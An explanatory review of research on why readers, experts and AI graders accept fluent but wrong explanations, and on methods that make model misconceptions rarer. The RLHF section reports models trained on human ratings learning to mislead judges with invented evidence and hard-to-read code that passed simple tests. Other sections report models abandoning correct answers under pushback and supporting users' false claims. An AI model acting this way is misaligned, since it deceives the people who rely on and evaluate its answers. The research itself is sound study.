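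On the two easier questions, the students clearly rated the correct answer as the most accurate. The hardest question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass gather in the middle after someone stirs the water. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which creates a flow that carries the scraps towards the centre. One ChatGPT answer instead referred to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents". The students rated its language as highly as that of the correct answer, and its accuracy almost as highly.

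Physicists who rated the answers in a pilot study gave ChatGPT lower marks than the students did. On the easier questions, students who thought they could have answered well judged more like the physicists. On the hardest question, students' confidence made almost no difference, probably because the topic was new to most of them. Only three physicists rated all the answers to that question, so the comparison is rough.

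Having the right answer doesn't always help readers catch errors. Ding, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Students' perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class*, had 40 students ask ChatGPT about exam questions they had got wrong. The students had the answer key and a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. ChatGPT answered 307 of 362 questions correctly, and the students agreed with 295 of those answers. They also agreed with 30 of its 55 wrong answers, and 19 students agreed with every answer they received. Since the assignment let them regain lost marks, some may have agreed just to finish it.

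Programmers with practical experience can still miss a language model's wrong answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to compare answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. The participants had 20 minutes and could run the code and search most of the web, but they missed 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers.

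Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. With so few people, they could have detected only a strong link. The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That share was high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

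### Why fluent text seems true

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. People judged the easily readable black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at about the chance rate.

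Later experiments on visual contrast have had mixed results, but the effect of repetition is robust. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

Knowing the facts does not fully prevent this, as Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). In one of their experiments, which *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* re-analysed, 39 people judged 176 statements. Half the statements concerned facts people were likely to know, and half appeared twice.

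Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, set out two explanations that Fazio and colleagues had compared. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they accept a statement because it feels easy or familiar, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they accept a false statement is

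(1 − K)·[F + (1 − F)·G].

If the feeling of ease comes first, the probability is

F + (1 − F)·(1 − K)·G.

Suppose K is 0.6 and G is 0.5. A new statement that doesn't feel familiar (F = 0) has a 20% chance of being accepted under either formula. If repetition raises F to 0.3, the chance rises to 26% under the first formula and 44% under the second. With F still at 0.3, someone who is certain to retrieve the right fact (K = 1) has a 0% chance of accepting the statement under the first formula and a 30% chance under the second.

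Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the second explanation. Schmidt and Heck ran three more experiments, which also suggested that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. But they could not rule out the first explanation if people's knowledge differs between true and false statements. They also warned that F may measure recognition or other effects of repetition as well as ease.

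Readers are also more likely to miss a shared misconception because it often agrees with what they already believe. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* notes that people process information more easily and accept it more readily when it fits their beliefs.

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two closely matched videos about force. One was correct, and the other taught two common misconceptions, that a moving object stores force and that it needs a force to keep moving. Each of the 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, watched one of the videos.

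Both groups were equally confident that they had understood the topic, but those who saw the misleading video had more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas afterward. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected learners to find the misconceptions more convincing than the correct physics, but the learners found them no more convincing.

The effect of repetition disappears when people focus on accuracy the first time they read a statement. Someone who checks an explanation for errors as they read may therefore be harder to mislead than someone who reads it for information and judges it later, though none of these experiments used a chatbot's explanations.

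### Can human ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If raters prefer answers that sound right, the language model may learn to give such answers whether or not they are correct.

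In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

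| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Afterward, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests the judges tried.

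It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

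Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the earlier problem disappeared. They did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback can encourage misleading answers but think the original experiment exaggerates the effect. The original human judgments are still evidence that people with little time accept polished wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them.

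### How an expert marks an explanation

People have caught these errors using six kinds of check. An invented example shows how the checks work together. A 6-volt battery lights two identical bulbs connected one after the other in a single loop. A student asks which is brighter, and a chatbot answers that they are equally bright because each bulb uses up half the current. The bulbs are equally bright, but the chatbot's explanation is a common misconception.

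1. Mark the explanation separately from the verdict. The verdict is right and the reason is wrong, so an examiner who looked only at the verdict would give full marks.

2. Check a quantity that must hold. Charge doesn't pile up in the wire, so the same current must return to the battery as leaves it. If each bulb has a resistance of 6 ohms, the current is 6/(6 + 6) = 0.5 amps everywhere in the loop. If each bulb used up half of it, none would return. What the bulbs use is energy. The battery supplies 6 × 0.5 = 3 watts, and each bulb turns 1.5 watts into light and heat. Aaronson's readers caught GPT-4's faulty density matrix with a similar check, because its probabilities added up to more than one.

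3. Change one condition so that the slogan and the concept give different answers. Replace the second bulb with one of 12 ohms. The current is now 6/18, or one third of an amp, throughout the loop. Power is the square of the current times the resistance, which gives 0.67 watts for the first bulb and 1.33 watts for the second. The second bulb is therefore brighter. Someone who thinks that each bulb uses up half the current would still say that they are equally bright.

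4. Ask for an application. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it. Would one work in the wire that leads back to the battery? It would, because the current there is the same as everywhere else. If the bulbs used up all the current, that fuse could never melt.

5. Repeat the question in other words. The expert might ask what a meter would read before and after the first bulb. If the model says that both readings are 0.5 amps, "uses up the current" may have been careless wording for using energy. If it says that the second reading is lower, the misconception has appeared again. It is best to ask in a new conversation. In the physics class that Ding and colleagues studied, ChatGPT changed its answer 41 times after further questions, and 34 of those changes were from right to wrong. The students often had to tell it their own wrong answer, which may have influenced it.

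6. Check the answer key. An expert solves the problem before looking at the key. If the 6-ohm and 12-ohm bulbs were connected side by side, each would get the full 6 volts, and the 6-ohm bulb would be brighter, at 6 watts against 3. A key written for that circuit would mark the correct answer in step 3 as wrong. Landsburg's readers found errors in his economics key by working through the problems themselves.

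A beginner can do some of these checks, such as using a battery, two bulbs and a meter to compare the current before and after a bulb. But choosing a revealing change, as in step 3, requires knowing what the misconception would predict. Researchers and readers have used the checks separately, so their successes don't show how much better a person would do by following all six.

### Experts also miss errors

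*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos, then had experts review it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something. This is consistent with how hard it is to mark an explanation that leaves out an essential condition, because there is no wrong sentence to object to.

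Experts may also understand a subject too well to notice how a beginner would read an explanation. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) describes an "expert blind spot", in which experts overlook novices' misconceptions and overestimate what novices already know. A physicist might read "uses up the current" as loose wording for using energy and move on, while a student might take it literally.

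Some mistakes come from haste. One physicist in Dahlkemper and colleagues' pilot study rejected the researchers' correct answer about the paper scraps, then admitted to rushing and probably misreading the question. Another participant later pointed out that the answer used "centrifugal force" imprecisely. The researchers kept the answer because the term is common in German textbooks and the explanation was otherwise complete.

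Even careful markers need to agree on what counts as an error. Before their experiment with programmers, Kabir and colleagues marked 517 ChatGPT answers sentence by sentence, recording factual, conceptual, coding and terminology errors as well as problems such as repetition. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two of the researchers initially scored 0.45. After they discussed their disagreements and cut the categories from 24 to 19, they scored 0.83 on a new set of answers.

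The work took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer, including time spent developing the categories. It found errors in 52% of the answers. Most teachers could not spend that long on every answer a student gets from a chatbot.

### Can models do the marking?

Models are much faster, and developers already use them to give students feedback. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. Seventy students answered up to 38 questions on an online platform, and GPT-4 commented on each answer. The platform gave GPT-4 the question, the correct solution and the marking guidelines.

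About 7% of the 2,389 comments contained an error. The rate was about 11% for comments on wrong student answers and 2.6% for comments on correct ones, so the students who most needed an explanation were more likely to get a faulty one.

| What went wrong | Comments |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 used an earlier table to work out the quartiles | 34 |
| It treated a yes/no variable for having children as the number of children | 30 |
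| It showed one formula for chi-squared and explained another | 14 |
| It rejected 0.3021 euros because the solution said 30 cents | 10 |
| It explained an ordinal variable, which has ordered categories, as if the order did not matter | 8 |
| It left out that Spearman's correlation is suitable for ordinal data | 6 |

Many of these errors were systematic, but few look like popular misconceptions. In the two most common errors, GPT-4 had the necessary information but used the wrong table or misread what a variable meant. Herklotz and colleagues were most concerned about convincing but false explanations, which students might learn without noticing the mistake. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful.

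The true error rate could be higher or lower than 7%. One researcher read every comment, and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so any error the first missed went uncounted. But they defined errors broadly, including anything likely to confuse a first-year student, which may have raised the count. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer graders may do better.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about how good such feedback is. Herklotz and colleagues cite some in which experts preferred a model's feedback to a person's. They also cite a 2024 study by Wan and Chen in which experts thought a third of the feedback needed major revision or rewriting.

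A grader that shares a misconception is likely to miss it if it has nothing else to judge by. For example, a model that wrongly treats current as used up by bulbs would accept both the verdict and the explanation in the answer about the two bulbs. A second model may not help, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An answer key containing only "equally bright" would not help either, because the verdict matches it. The grader needs a key that also includes the reason, which is that the current is the same throughout the loop.

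The Munich study shows that a grader given a full solution can still grade incorrectly by misapplying it. The study does not directly test shared misconceptions, because the researchers did not check whether GPT-4 would have made the students' mistakes if it had taken the exam.

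## What makes these errors rarer, and which remain?

Readers and automatic graders both miss mistakes, so it would help if models made fewer of them. In programming, the best models now avoid many of the errors that beginners make.

### Thirty Python misconceptions

In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) took 30 known misconceptions about Python from an online collection. They had Claude Fable 5 write two questions about each, one true/false and one with four options. The questions test code tracing, or working out what a program does without running it. Each question has at least one wrong answer that a student with the misconception would give. Yeltekin and Bauer checked all 60 questions by hand and revised four.

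One program creates an empty list called lst and then tests this condition:

len(lst) > 0 and lst[0] == 1

The program prints that the first element is 1 if the condition is true, and "safe" otherwise. The list has length 0, so the part before "and" is false. Both parts must be true for the whole condition to be true, so Python skips the second part and the program prints "safe". A student who thinks that Python always evaluates both parts would expect it to try to read the first element of an empty list and stop with an error.

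Yeltekin and Bauer gave the questions to 13 models. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Correct (of 60) | Correct without options (of 27) | Gave the misconception answer when asked to | Picked the misconception from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 27 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 25 | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 26 | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 60 | 25 | 86.7% | 88.3% |
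| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 58 | 24 | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57 | 26 | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 17 | 38.3% | 53.3% |

All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Qwen2.5 7B and its coding version each got 50 right (83%), compared with about 22 expected from guessing. Only 27 questions made sense without their options, and the frontier models made a few mistakes when they answered those without the options.

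For the third results column, the prompt described a misconception and asked the model to answer as a student who had it. Claude Opus 5 chose the misconception answer on 58 of the 60 questions. It could work out the answer the mistaken rule gives, although it never followed that rule in its own answers. The four-option questions are better evidence of this ability, because any wrong answer to a true/false question counts as the misconception.

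Qwen3-Coder often started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem correctly. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to its training on large amounts of correct code. Such training can't be the whole explanation, because the coding version of Qwen2.5 7B followed the misconception more often (53%) than the general version did (38%).

The perfect scores warrant some caution because a language model wrote the questions, and other frontier models may find such questions easier than those written by a teacher who has watched students fail. Yeltekin and Bauer also report no student scores on these questions. The answers are easy to verify, however, because anyone can run the program.

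### Why checkable subjects may improve first

The high scores may also be partly due to post-training on tasks that software can check by running code. Suppose a model in this training predicts an error for the program above. The software runs the program, gets "safe", and gives the model no reward. This discourages a misconception every time it appears, however many web pages repeat it. A human rater with the same misconception would reward the wrong answer.

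If this is right, misconceptions should fade fastest in programming and calculation. They may last longer in explanations, because a check on the final answer gives full reward to "equally bright" even if the model adds that each bulb uses up half the current. When experts disagree about a definition, such as whether to describe a superposition as several states at once, there is no agreed answer to check against. A program also can't test practical folklore, such as the belief that a padlock in the browser makes a website trustworthy.

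To test this hypothesis, researchers would have to follow misconceptions in both kinds of subject through the same training. The Python result also has a simpler possible explanation. Published code usually has to run, so web text about Python may contain fewer errors than web text about quantum computing.

### Larger models

A larger model has room for more exceptions to familiar patterns, so it should depend less on what sounds right. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, saved at different points in pretraining. The prompt gave examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were 287 surprising truths and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles".

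During training, the models switched back and forth between judging what was true and what sounded true. In a related test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Larger models followed the misleading pattern less often, but their scores swung in the same way on harder tasks.

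Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general methods compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training text may determine which the model uses. They also gave two saved versions of OLMo 3 32B the same post-training in mathematics. One then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the other 29.8%. Training on checkable problems may therefore help more or less in other subjects depending on the model's state beforehand.

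Some surprising truths are debatable. One test item is the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year of 88 Earth days. This is true if a day is the time from one sunrise to the next, about 176 Earth days, but false if it is a single rotation, which takes 59.

Finished assistants have become better at rejecting plainly stated myths, as their later TruthfulQA scores suggest. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements, including the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted four, and the older GPT-4o accepted 12. Psychology students in an earlier study accepted more than half. The newer models differ in training as well as size, so these scores don't isolate the effect of size. The list also counts "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm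 to people" as a myth, which many readers would dispute.

### Post-training for honest answers

Developers can also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know, which reduces the incentive to guess. Recent results are mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 invented facts and flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly more likely to be discouraging or dismissive. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering without access to sources. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

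A model can know a lot and still answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th for admitting ignorance instead of answering wrongly. These results don't separate misconceptions from other factual errors.

Expressing uncertainty should help more with invented birthdays than with misconceptions, because a model may give a popular error with high confidence. Hu, Tong and colleagues found a comparable result when they tried to detect Llama 3.1 8B's errors in telling similar scientists apart. They measured how often a detection method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where chance is 0.5. Methods based on signs of uncertainty scored only 0.53 to 0.58, while a method that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists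 scored 0.99.

### More reasoning

Working through intermediate steps can help a model account for a condition that it would miss by relying on a familiar association. With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on the scientist questions fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

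Claude improved most on questions where it could state both decisive facts when asked separately. Its error rate on these fell from 19.0% to 2.6%, compared with a drop from 39.7% to 28.9% on the others. In the relativity test, reasoning likewise removed most of GPT-5.2's physics errors, but it still misread the drone picture.

Reasoning helps less when the user already believes the false claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. An AI judge, checked against human ratings, decided whether each response agreed with the claim. The table shows how often responses disagreed with false claims and how often they agreed with true ones.

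| Model | False claims: little or no reasoning | With reasoning | True claims: little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

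Every model challenged more false claims with reasoning, but still left 26% to 42% of them unchallenged. Qwen3 8B also accepted fewer true claims, so part of its gain came from disagreeing more often overall. At the strongest level, where the user asked for a one-sided article, the models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims even with reasoning. Some of these failures may come from following that request.

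Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of the responses, the reasoning included expressions of doubt. In most of those cases, the model then made small errors while collecting evidence for the claim and built on them in later steps. The researchers suggest that a model can backtrack from a wrong step in mathematics, but gets weaker signals that a factual statement is wrong. This fits the hypothesis about checkable subjects, though they did not test it.

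### A search tool

Search gives the model documents to read, so its answer depends less on what was common in its training data. Koopman and Zuccon added one passage from a general web collection to each question about a psychology myth. With the passages, the number of myths accepted, out of 50, fell from four to none for Llama 4 and rose from four to five for Gemini.

Koopman and Zuccon then replaced the web passage with one that a language model had written to support the myth. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. When the passage instead explained why the myth was false, only GPT-4o still accepted any myths (8%). A search that returns a popular page repeating the misconception could therefore make the answer worse. Koopman and Zuccon expect scientific articles to work better than social media posts, but did not compare the two.

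### Changing the training text

Developers could remove false passages from the training text or pair them with corrections. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. It combined 1,611 false claims, each labelled as false and followed by a correction, with 30,609 ordinary questions and correct answers.

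After this training, the models' average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. They rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that were not in the training data, up from 45.8%. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. When the training covered only health claims, one model rejected 84% of new false health claims but only 62% of political ones and 69% of scientific ones. The models therefore seem to learn more than the individual corrections, though the effect is weaker in subjects the training did not cover.

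Raza and colleagues did not report how the models treated true claims that sound false, and they left over-correction for later work. Part of the gain may therefore come from the models answering "false" more often.

Wen, Wu and colleagues instead tried choosing the pretraining text, in a small experiment that continued the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B. The model's score on the test with the 1, 2, 3 pattern kept swinging when the documents were random, but became stable when they were documents that had earlier helped the model solve the sums. The researchers did not try this with misconceptions.

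### Misconceptions inside an ordinary request

Models judged brain myths well but often failed to correct them in a teacher's request, and other tests show the same gap. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 falsehoods, each worded in five ways. When the question presupposed the falsehood, the model was wrong on 18 of the 25. With each of the other four wordings, it was wrong on one to four. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

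*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found the same kind of gap in several models and languages, though it was smaller for Qwen 3.5. Models objected less to errors the user attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. Their objections often mixed agreement with correction, so a user could miss the correction.

Models also seem to raise few false alarms without a special warning. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. The two requests in each pair differed only in one faulty premise. The models wrongly criticised the sound request in 24 of 4,400 responses (0.55%), but noticed the fault in only 49% of the flawed requests.

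### Warning the model about mistakes

General advice given to a model before it answers can backfire, as the American Statistical Association's principles did on some questions about p-values. Even when a warning to look for mistakes works, it may also make the model object to true statements.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 585 patient questions that each make a false assumption, such as that surgery is the only treatment for a particular cancer. GPT-5 fully corrected the assumption in 42% of its answers, and no other model did better. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by keeping only questions that one of three earlier models had failed to correct.

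The researchers then used software to find a better warning prompt. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the myths from 41% to 88%, but lowered its score on 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained no false assumption from 96% to 68%. Adding a separate AI agent to watch for false assumptions changed both scores more. The score of a system built on GPT-4o rose from 2% to 81% on the myths and fell from 90% to 35% on the sound questions. The 150 sound questions were a demanding test because language models had already wrongly flagged them as containing a falsehood.

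Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off on four sets of questions. One of their methods has the model identify any false assumptions before answering, which is close to asking for common errors first. It was among the best at catching false assumptions, but it did worst overall once they accounted for how rarely questions contain them.

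They estimated from 100 real chatbot questions that about 13% rest on a false assumption. If V_F is the average score on those questions and V_T the average on the rest, both from 1 to 5, the expected score is

V = 0.13·V_F + 0.87·V_T.

V_F has a weight of 13%, so raising it by the maximum of 4 points adds 0.52 to the total. Losing 0.6 points on ordinary questions cancels that gain. Answering directly, with no warning, had the best expected score. The formula treats an unnecessary correction as being as harmful as a missed myth, which may be wrong for a cancer patient. The 13% is also uncertain, since two earlier estimates were 21% and 25%.

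Wang and colleagues traced the problem to weak fact-checking. When Gemini 3 Flash judged single assumptions from the cancer questions, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It accepted 22% of the true ones with reasoning on and 31% with web search. The model did better on simpler facts from an online database, accepting 74% of the true assumptions, or 76% with web search.

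A small model can make the opposite mistake when the task changes. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 16% of the true assumptions about cancer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether the same model could judge if whole questions from Reddit were sound. It accepted most of them, including those with a false premise, which it scored 0.84 on average, compared with 0.93 for sound questions.
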